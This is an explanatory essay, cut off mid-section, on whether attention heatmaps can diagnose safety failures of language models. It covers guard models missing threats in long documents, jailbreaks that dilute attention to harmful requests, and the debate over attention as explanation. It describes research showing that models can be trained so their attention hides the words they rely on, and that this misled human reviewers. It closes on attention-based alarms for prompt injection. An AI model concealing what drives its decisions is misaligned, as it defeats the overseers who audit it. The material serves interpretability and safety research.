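# When attention patterns can and cannot explain a model's safety failures

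## What attention weights are and what a safety diagnosis claims from them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much information the token takes from each earlier one. Researchers can record these weights for any input and colour the text by them to make a heatmap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates both the popularity of these heatmaps and the debate over whether they explain anything to the first years of transformers. Safety researchers now use them to say why a model missed harmful text or complied with a request it normally refuses.

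Suppose a company screens uploaded files with a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Someone uploads 20,000 tokens of meeting notes, with a 60-token passage in the middle where the writer threatens to kill a colleague. The guard model outputs "safe". An engineer records the attention weights and plots their averages as a heatmap. The threat receives 0.5% of the attention and barely shows on the heatmap. The engineer concludes that the guard model missed the threat because it gave the threat almost no attention.

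This failure is common. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) buried harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models on the result. Unsafe recall, the share of unsafe items that a guard model labels unsafe, fell by about 50 percentage points on average as the inputs grew from roughly 250 words to 32,000. One model's recall fell from 86% to almost zero. The engineer's explanation is also common, and judging it requires knowing what the coloured numbers are.

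### How a head turns queries and keys into weights

Attention takes place in heads, parallel units within a layer that each copy information between token positions. At every position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A head multiplies this vector (after rescaling it) by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To update token $t$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $t$, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query. A softmax then converts these scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

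$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $i$, and the table of these weights for one input is the head's attention pattern. The head adds up the value vectors $v_i$, each scaled by its weight. A fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, converts the sum into a vector $o_t$ that has the same size as the residual stream, and the layer adds this vector to the stream at position $t$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the output of an attention layer as the plain sum of its heads' outputs.

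A toy guard model with three input tokens, "lunch", "kill" and "verdict", shows the arithmetic. The model computes its label from the last token, called the decision token. Let the decision token's query be (1, 1, 1, 1), and let the keys be (1, 1, 1, 1) for "lunch", (1, −1, 0, 0) for "kill" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "verdict". The dot products are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 1, whose exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the attention weights. Let each value vector have two entries, the first favouring the label "safe" and the second "unsafe", and let $W_O$ leave the vectors unchanged.

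| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lunch | 2 | 0.665 | (0.3, 0) | (0.200, 0) |
| kill | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.450) |
| verdict | 1 | 0.245 | (0.2, 0) | (0.049, 0) |
| Sum | | 1.000 | | (0.249, 0.450) |

"Kill" has the smallest weight but makes the largest contribution, so this head pushes towards "unsafe". If the value vector for "Kill" were (0, 0.5) instead, the sum would be (0.249, 0.045) and the head would push towards "safe", but the heatmap would be the same.

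*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that an attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it copies from, while its value vectors and $W_O$ separately determine what it copies. The paper also reports that heads with nothing to match often attend to a default token whose value vector is small. A heatmap shows that token in the strongest colour even though the head copies almost nothing from it, so many of the paper's attention diagrams scale each weight by the length of the value vector.

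### Why one heatmap covers little of the computation

Attention is worth examining because it is the only part of a standard transformer layer that moves information between positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately, and so do the rescaling steps. A threat in the middle of a document can therefore influence the label only if some head at a later position attends to it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding which parts of a prompt an output depends on, gives a computer-checked proof of a precise version of this claim. The effect of a small change at an earlier token on a head's output is at most the head's attention weight on that token times a factor set by the head's matrices and vectors. If no chain of attention leads from the earlier token to the later one, the effect is zero. The result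 does not cover hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also carry information across positions.

Even a fairly small open model such as Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, which produce 1,152 attention patterns for every input. A single heatmap can show only one of these patterns or an average of them. An average can mislead because attention to harmful text is uneven across heads. Chen and colleagues found that 5% of the heads held between 28% and 52% of all the attention on the harmful passage, depending on the guard model. The engineer's figure of 0.5% could therefore describe two very different models, one in which all 1,152 heads put about 0.5% of their attention on the threat, and another in which a dozen heads put half of their attention on it and the other 1,140 put none.

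Attention patterns also don't show what the model does with information after it reaches a token. By Elhage and colleagues' count, MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and no attention pattern records what they compute. A guard model might copy the content of a threat to the decision token correctly and then fail to convert it into the label "unsafe".

Heatmaps are harder to interpret in later layers because the word shown at a position no longer fully describes the vector there. The vector represents that word alone only at the bottom of the network, and each layer adds information copied from other positions. Elhage and colleagues showed how this works in a model with two layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the next position. A head in the second layer then attends to positions that hold a copy of the current token,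 and so finds the word that followed it last time. The second head attends to a word because of the word before it, but the heatmap doesn't show that reason. In a guard model, an early head could similarly copy the gist of a threat to the full stop that ends the paragraph, and the decision token could get it from there. The heatmap would then show strong attention to punctuation. Elhage and colleagues concluded that attention patterns are easy to interpret when heads act in isolation but can mislead when heads build on each other's output.

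The only available estimate of how often information takes such indirect routes is fairly favorable to heatmaps. On Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues estimated that direct attention from the positions producing the output accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a piece of the prompt. Their prompts came from ordinary software, though, and the share may differ for safety verdicts on long documents.

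### The two failures and the diagnosis of each

One of the two failures at issue is a guard model missing harmful text. To measure attention, Chen and colleagues took the attention weights from the decision token, averaged them across heads, summed them over the harmful span (the tokens that carry the harmful content) and averaged the result across layers. In the six guard models they examined, attention to the span fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest inputs to the longest. Some fall is expected because the weights must add up to 1 and every added token takes a share. Chen and colleagues interpret the fall as the mechanism of the failure, and they support this interpretation with correlations and some direct interventions.

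The other failure is compliance, in which a chat model answers a harmful request that it would normally refuse because someone has surrounded the request with other text. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, summed each head's attention from the last input token to the harmful request, then divided that by the same sum for the request on its own. In one chat model, Gemma2-9B-It, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of an automated attack to about 0.3 by the end. They say the model gradually reduces its attention to the request, "ultimately causing a jailbreak". Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, give a similar diagnosis for models that accept images, naming insufficient attention to the dangerous object in a picture as one of the key causes of unsafe answers.

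### Description, attribution and cause

The engineer's sentence about the meeting notes runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The mildest claim simply describes the attention weights on the threat as low. Anyone with access to the model can measure the weights, but calling them low requires a comparison. The threat made up 60 of 20,000 tokens, or 0.3% of the input, and had 0.5% of the attention, so it had more attention per token than the document's average. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), a study of models that judge images, builds this comparison into its measure. It divides the share of attention on a hazard by the share of image tokens that the hazard covers, so a value of 1 means no preference. By that measure the engineer's threat would score about 1.7, and the pale colour on the page would reflect the length of the document more than it reflects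 the guard model.

An attribution is the further claim that the threat contributed little to the output. People often make this claim without noticing. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) recommends attention heatmaps for diagnosis and equates the attention weight on a word with how much that word contributed to the model's verdict. The toy example above is a counterexample, and Xu and colleagues proved that the equation can fail in both directions. A head can have any attention pattern and still transmit nothing. A head can also give a piece of text a weight of about two billionths even though changing that text flips the output.

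These cases were constructed, and attention weights seemed less misleading in real models. Xu and colleagues examined 11,746 pieces of prompt that Qwen3-8B used in producing its output, and every one had a weight of at least 0.01 in at least 11 heads. So if no head attends to a passage, the model probably did not use it. But the engineer's average cannot show that no head attended to the threat, and a lot of text that a model attends to has no effect on its output.

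Fixing the guard model depends on the causal claim that the low weights produced the wrong label and that higher weights would have produced "unsafe". Measurements from a run in which nothing was altered cannot establish this. A long document lowers the weight on the threat and may also impair the guard model in other ways, for instance by being longer than the documents in its training data. Low weights and wrong labels would then occur together without one causing the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions using a ladder from the theory of causation, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. "Guard models miss threats when attention is low" is an association, while "Raising attention makes guard models catch more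 threats" is a claim about an intervention. The engineer's claim is a counterfactual, the highest level, because it concerns what would have happened to one particular document if the weights had been higher.

To test a causal claim, researchers change something inside the model and run it again. They can remove a component's output (ablation), block chosen attention weights (attention knockout) or copy in an activation from another run (activation patching). *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* first measures attention to the hazard, then, in a separate experiment, multiplies the weights on it by 16 before the softmax scales them to add up to 1. The evidence from Park and colleagues is harder to interpret. When they added a short written summary of the picture to the prompt, attention to the object rose and the model's internal activations separated dangerous from harmless requests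 more clearly. But the summary also puts the danger into words, so the better separation may not come from the extra attention. The separation shrank when they removed the image, so the image contributes something beyond the summary, but they did not change the attention weights alone in that test.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on keeping the two apart and treats a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, to be tested like any other claim. Testing it is difficult because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead use proxies, whose conclusions can vary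 from task to task.

Attention-based explanations can easily seem plausible. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that attention maps resemble the way people read, and they regard the maps as a source of hypotheses that still need a causal test. A person who skims a long file misses the paragraphs they skip, so when a guard model misses a threat that received little attention, it is easy to believe that the low attention caused the miss. If that explanation is wrong, the engineer may spend a month raising the model's attention to threats while the fault lies in what the MLPs do with them.

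## The case that attention weights do not explain a prediction

Most of the case against using attention weights as explanations dates from 2019 and 2020. Critics raised three objections that are easy to confuse. Attention weights may agree poorly with other measures of which words mattered. Very different weights may give the same output. And a developer may be able to train a model to put almost no attention weight on words it relies on. Any one can hold without the others, and each causes a different problem for the engineer with the missed threat.

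The critics mostly tested small models of a type that transformers have since replaced. In these models, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called the hidden state, at each position. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight and passes the weighted sum to a classifier. Each word has one weight, and there are no heads or layers to choose between, so a heatmap of the weights ought to be easiest to interpret here.

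### Weak agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTMs to classify film reviews, news articles and medical records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Besides attention weights, they computed two other importance scores for each word. The gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the attention ranking with each of the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

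Across datasets and classes, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84. The BiLSTM therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement. Its hidden state at the word "waste" contains information from the whole review, so the attention weight at that position applies to more than the word itself.

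Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth for importance either, and no one has established how high their correlation with attention should be. Explanation methods in general tend to disagree with each other, which is the subject of *Order in the Court* (2021). But gradients and leave-one-out scores usually correlated much better with each other than attention did with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

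Another worry is that Kendall's τ counts every word in the text, including the many whose order is just noise. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) avoided this by counting how many words a person would have to check, in order of attention, before reaching the single most influential one. On one of the paper's tasks, attention from ordinary training still missed the words the model relied on. Training the attention to match words people had marked as relevant largely fixed the problem.

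Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors reveal about the original words. To measure a vector's importance, they removed it by setting its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1 and ran the classifier again. Their main models had a final attention layer over sentences, usually ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the label. One likely reason is redundancy. If several sentences in a question are about sport, any of them is enough to classify it.

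Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradients changed the label sooner than ranking by attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as it did so later. In the models with attention over hundreds of words, the label often did not change until the removals reached words with tiny weights. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

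These experiments undermine attributions based on attention weights. The late label changes are the most relevant result for the engineer, because they show that many small weights can together decide a label. The threat may therefore have contributed even though it received only 0.5% of the attention. However, attention did better than a random ranking, and none of these experiments raised the weight on a neglected word to see whether the label improved.

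### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. The median change was small for many texts, even when one word originally had a large weight.

A second test searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. For many texts, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as its measure allows.

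The main exception was a task in which models checked hospital records for a diabetes diagnosis. The records averaged 1,858 tokens, and a few words indicated the diagnosis. When the model labelled a record positive, moving attention away from those words changed the prediction. This closely resembles a guard model finding a short threat in a long document. But when the model labelled a record negative, very different weights again gave the same output, and a guard model's "safe" label is also a negative. The comparison doesn't settle the engineer's case, because the meeting notes did contain a threat, while most of the negative records presumably contained no evidence of diabetes.

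Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, worked out why BiLSTMs are so indifferent to their weights. The final classifier is linear, so its score for a text is a weighted average of the scores it would give to each hidden state alone:

$$W\sum_i a_i h_i + b = \sum_i a_i\,(W h_i + b)$$

If every hidden state would score 2 on its own, the text scores 2 whatever the attention weights are. The trained models came close to this. On news articles, a single hidden state gave the model's predicted class a probability of 0.89 on average, even though most words in an article don't indicate its topic. Tutek and Šnajder then added a training penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. The average fell to 0.62, and the weights mattered more. On film reviews, shuffling them lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 43 points instead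 of 13.

Attention weights stop mattering once the encoder has spread the answer across all positions. The same could happen in a guard model whose early layers copy the gist of a threat to hundreds of later tokens.

The model's own attention layer might never produce these alternative weights, which weakens them as evidence. Jain and Wallace partly concede this, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made it a central part of their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*.

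*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved a related result for transformers, that different attention weights can give the same head output. Suppose the value vector of "kill" lies exactly halfway between those of two other tokens. A head that puts a weight of 0.6 on "kill" would give the same output if it put 0 there and added 0.3 to each of the other two.

Overlaps of this general kind are unavoidable in long inputs. Let the input have $n$ tokens and let each value vector have $d_v$ entries. Stack the vectors that the head can add to the residual stream, one per token, as the rows of a matrix $T$. If $a$ is the row of attention weights, the head's output is $aT$. A change $\delta$ to the weights has no effect on the output if $\delta T = 0$, and the weights still add up to 1 if the entries of $\delta$ add up to 0. The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, so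 the possible changes form a space with at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

dimensions. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions also keeps them positive. In BERT, an early transformer that Brunner and colleagues studied, $d_v$ is 64. For the engineer's 20,000 tokens and value vectors with 128 entries, there would be at least 19,871 independent ways to change one token's row of weights without changing what the head outputs.

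They also removed the part of the weights that had no effect on a head's output and compared the rest with the original weights. The two were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged more and more as texts grew to 128. BERT's middle layers put a lot of attention on the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared after the correction. Someone looking at a heatmap of the original weights would have tried to explain a peak that had no effect on the head's output.

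The proof shows that nobody can work out the weights from the output, but the weights may still have contributed to it. Many sets of prices add up to the same bill, yet the actual prices still determined the total. The proof also guarantees only small changes to the weights, so it doesn't imply that any particular weight could fall from 0.6 to 0. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that Brunner and colleagues treated the weights as free, whereas a head has to compute them from queries and keys, and the number of alternatives it can produce depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) nevertheless regards the problem as real for relatively long inputs, which are the ones where guard models fail.

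Ordinary training can also produce models that perform similarly but have different attention weights. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to continue strings of nested brackets. The natural method is to attend to the last bracket that is still open. All the models they compared reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention patterns varied widely and typically did not match this method. Wen and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable first layer, a model can solve the task perfectly while its second layer spreads attention evenly over all brackets. Bracket strings are far simpler than language, but the result is a reason not to generalise from one guard model's heatmap to another model that gives the same labels.

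### Hiding the words a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, thought it unsurprising that a search could find alternative weights, and noted that nobody would rely on weights that the model never produces. They therefore changed the training, so that the misleading weights were the model's own. They chose a set of words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

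$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} a_i\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of chosen words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as the chosen words receive more attention. In each task, a model needed these words to reach full accuracy. In one task, the label was the gender of the person in a biography, and the chosen words were the pronouns.

The penalty worked on both BERT and BiLSTMs. In BERT, it applied to attention from the position used for classification, which plays the role of the decision token. Pruthi and colleagues also blocked attention between the chosen words and the other words, so that the information could not travel through neighbouring positions. The table gives their results for BERT with the strongest penalty and attention averaged over heads.

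| Task (chosen words) | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal training | Attention on the words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon (gender words) | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | below 0.001% |
| Gender (pronouns) | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |
| Sentiment (the review, not the added sentence) | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.6% | below 0.001% |
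| Admission (rank and percentile) | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 75.2% | below 0.01% |

In the gender task, attention on the pronouns fell from 80.8% to almost nothing, but accuracy stayed 27 points above what BERT could reach without the pronouns, so the model must still have used them. Looking at heads one by one would not have exposed this, because a variant of the penalty that targeted the head with the most attention worked about as well. The method did fail in places, such as the sentiment task, where the two smaller types of model lost a lot of accuracy along with the attention.

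Pruthi and colleagues identified two of the ways the smaller models used the pronouns despite giving them little attention. After training a BiLSTM with the penalty, they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly because its hidden states had already carried the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model that could not pass information between words dropped to about 50% in the same test. It had kept its accuracy by making the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that even a tiny attention weight on them made a difference. This fits the bound that Xu and colleagues proved, in which a head's matrices and vectors can make up for a low attention weight.

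The manipulated heatmaps also misled people. Three graduate students saw biographies with the model's predicted occupations and the words highlighted by attention, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated weights, although the model was about as accurate and still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the originals. The sample is tiny, but the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

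Manipulability matters most when the person supplying the heatmap has something to hide, such as a vendor who wants to show that a guard model ignores users' ethnicity. Pruthi and colleagues' result means that near-zero attention can't prove that a model ignored a word, even when the measurement is correct. They did not show that ordinary training hides a model's use of a word, and nobody has suggested that the engineer's guard model was trained to hide it.

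### Why not use a method made for the job?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain a prediction. In most of the papers they reviewed, the goal was to show the model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods, which score each input word by its effect on the output, are designed for this. Most of them cover the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step, at which the vectors may already mix several words. Researchers even test attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova wondered why they don't use the gradients instead. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and usually one backward pass.

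They didn't claim that saliency methods are reliable. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Scores for single words also show little about how the words interact.

The engineer could follow Bastings and Filippova's advice by deleting the 60-token threat and running the guard model again. If the score for "unsafe" barely changed, the engineer would know, without a heatmap, that the threat contributed little. But the engineer also wants to know why, and the deletion test gives the same result whether the heads failed to copy the threat or later layers failed to use it. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention's role inside a model is a legitimate research question, so their argument applies to heatmaps used as attributions and does not settle the engineer's causal claim.

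### The same questions in transformers

Much of this evidence comes from models in which attention plays a small role. A BiLSTM moves information between words without attention, and uses attention only to combine the results at the end. Bastings and Filippova cite work showing that random attention weights barely hurt text classifiers, while equal weights badly hurt translation models. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, similarly reports that attention agreed with importance measures on tasks that involve two texts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, but not on tasks with one. In a standard transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so the BiLSTM results don't automatically apply.

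Attention heatmaps also did poorly in later tests on transformers. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) included two transformers that answer questions about images. The researchers removed the part of the input with the largest weight in the last attention layer and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. One of the transformers, LXMERT, became more confident in about 40% of cases, so the most highlighted part had been lowering its confidence. Attention weights can't show whether an input supports or counts against an answer, because they are never negative. In smaller text classifiers the rate was 28% for news topics and 31% for customer reviews, and it tended to rise as layers were added. A guard model's heatmap could likewise highlight a passage that made the model more likely to choose the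 label "safe".

Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied models that generate text in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. In GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and a small LLaMA model, average attention to a token 80 positions back was 82% to 92% lower than to a token 5 positions back. The models with the fastest drop were not reliably the worst at recalling facts from earlier in the text, so a steep drop in average attention is not by itself a sign of failure.

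Dangal and Shakya also raised attention directly, by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head before the softmax. Attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smallest LLaMA model predicted no better, a larger LLaMA model seemed to do worse in two preliminary runs, and the gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya concluded that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. But the intervention was weak. In the smallest LLaMA model, the average weight rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they confirmed the rise only at a distance of 5 tokens, not at the distances of 40 to 90 where they looked for better predictions. They also boosted function words, whereas the engineer would need to boost the threat itself.

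## The case that attention weights can explain or warn

Jain and Wallace found that a film review kept its negative score when the attention was on "was" instead of "waste". They used a search to pick the new weights for that one review, and did not train a model that would compute them. This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, but the search changed the weights separately. Such weights were also easy to find. The film reviews average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each one to a single score, so a great many weightings are bound to give the same result.

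Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a possible explanation of a prediction. More recent work relies on a weaker claim, that attention patterns can warn of a failure even if they don't explain it. The engineer with the missed threat needs an explanation to repair the guard model, but a warning would be enough to decide which documents a person should read.

### Four tests for a trained model

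Wiegreffe and Pinter trained BiLSTMs on six of Jain and Wallace's two-way classification tasks and proposed four tests of whether the weights mean anything.

The easiest test is to retrain the model with equal weights on every word. If the retrained model does as well, the original didn't need attention, and its weights are no evidence for either side of the debate. On the two news tasks, equal weights lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks. The largest drop in score, 0.07, was on the diabetes records.

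To measure how much attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. The weights hardly changed on single sentences from film reviews, but they changed a lot on hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis. That makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace's search could change those weights too, but it also means that a heatmap for a negative verdict, such as a guard model's "safe", depends partly on the seed.

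For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that scores each word without seeing its neighbours. They fixed each word's weight in advance and compared weights from several sources. The table gives F1 scores for the four remaining tasks. In the anaemia task, a model judges from hospital records whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic.

| Model and source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
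|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

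In every task, the simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This is only indirect evidence about how the BiLSTM makes predictions, because a word can matter for a task without affecting the BiLSTM's output.

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, which repairs the flaw in Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model, $a$, to give the same outputs as the original model, $b$, with different attention weights. The training loss for each text was

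$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the gap between the two models' output probabilities, KL measures how far the new weights $\alpha_a$ depart from the original weights $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that departure counts.

Such models exist for all four tasks. Their F1 scores stayed within 0.01 of the original model's, while their attention weights moved, on average, by more than half the largest possible distance. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this confirms Jain and Wallace's suspicion. They add that searching for alternative weights separately for each text had greatly exaggerated how easily the weights can change without changing the output.

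The simple network mostly performed poorly with the adversaries' weights. This was clearest on the film reviews, where the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because that adversary's own score had dropped to 0.690. On anaemia, the simple network did well with the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few informative words are enough to classify these records, so the adversary could not move its weights far from them.

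Ordinary training thus seems to produce informative weights, and getting the same predictions with uninformative ones takes deliberate effort. That helps the engineer's case, because nobody trained the guard model to mislead. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only BiLSTMs.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Jain and Wallace required an explanation to be exclusive, meaning that attention weights do not explain a prediction if very different weights would have produced the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue in their paper that people offer attention as one possible explanation among several, so the existence of another doesn't make it false. They had first replied in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper to address some of its criticisms.

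They also concede that Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores is convincing. They accept exclusivity as a sensible requirement for explanations that have to show which inputs were responsible for the output, but reject it for explanations that only have to give a person a plausible account. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study of attention-based explanations, notes that both sides argued mainly from experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support.

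If the engineer only wants to know which weights the guard model used, it doesn't matter whether other weights would give the same output. But the engineer also believes that more attention on the threat would have led to "unsafe". A weighting that puts a lot of attention on the threat but would still have led to "safe" is direct evidence against this belief.

In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher defend attention in transformers more firmly and argue that the formal objections to it are mistaken. They compute what they call efficient attention, which keeps only the effective components of an attention matrix. They report that on tasks where context matters, efficient attention gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output. The engineer's heatmap shows the raw weights, so this defence does not cover it.

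### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that researchers were making no progress by treating an explanation method's faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. They traced the existing tests to three assumptions, which they did not endorse.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models cast doubt on attention, because two models can have the same outputs but different heatmaps. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg think Jain and Wallace's search relies on it. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A heatmap can be faithful only if something like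 this assumption holds. Threats fit it very poorly, because what "kill" contributes depends on whether "him" or "the lights" follows.

Any explanation simplifies what the model did, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. They leave this graded standard as an open problem. Two testable criteria for faithfulness are comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how much it changes when only those words remain. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute both measures to earlier papers, although Kadem and Zheng credit them with formalising faithfulness as a set of criteria that includes these two.

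Evidence from text classifiers fits the view that attention weights can explain a model's output to varying degrees. Attention agreed better with other measures of importance when the encoder processed each word separately, and the weights mattered more when Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty that tied each hidden state to its own word. In 2021, Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied attention weights by learned scores that depend on the word but not on its context. The scaled weights did better in tests of faithfulness across five types of encoder and five classification tasks, without reducing the classifiers' accuracy. All these gains came from strengthening the link between a weight and the word at its position. They also required changes to the model or its training, whereas the engineer's guard model is already finished.

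The results are less encouraging when heatmaps are graded separately on short and long inputs. In Brunner and colleagues' study of BERT, attention weights that had no effect on a head's output distorted the heatmaps only for longer texts. A heatmap may therefore be reasonably faithful on a single paragraph but misleading on the 20,000 tokens where the guard model failed.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps its users. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the heatmap looked sensible. The heatmap would therefore be useful as a warning of errors, but it would not show how the model reached its answer.

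### An alarm for hidden instructions

The best-known alarm based on attention is for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document so that the model reading it follows that instruction instead of the user's. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) observed what they call the distraction effect, in which certain heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the hidden one.

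To find these heads, Hung and colleagues used 30 random sentences, with and without a simple hidden instruction. For each head they added up the attention weights from the last input token to the user's instruction. They kept a head if

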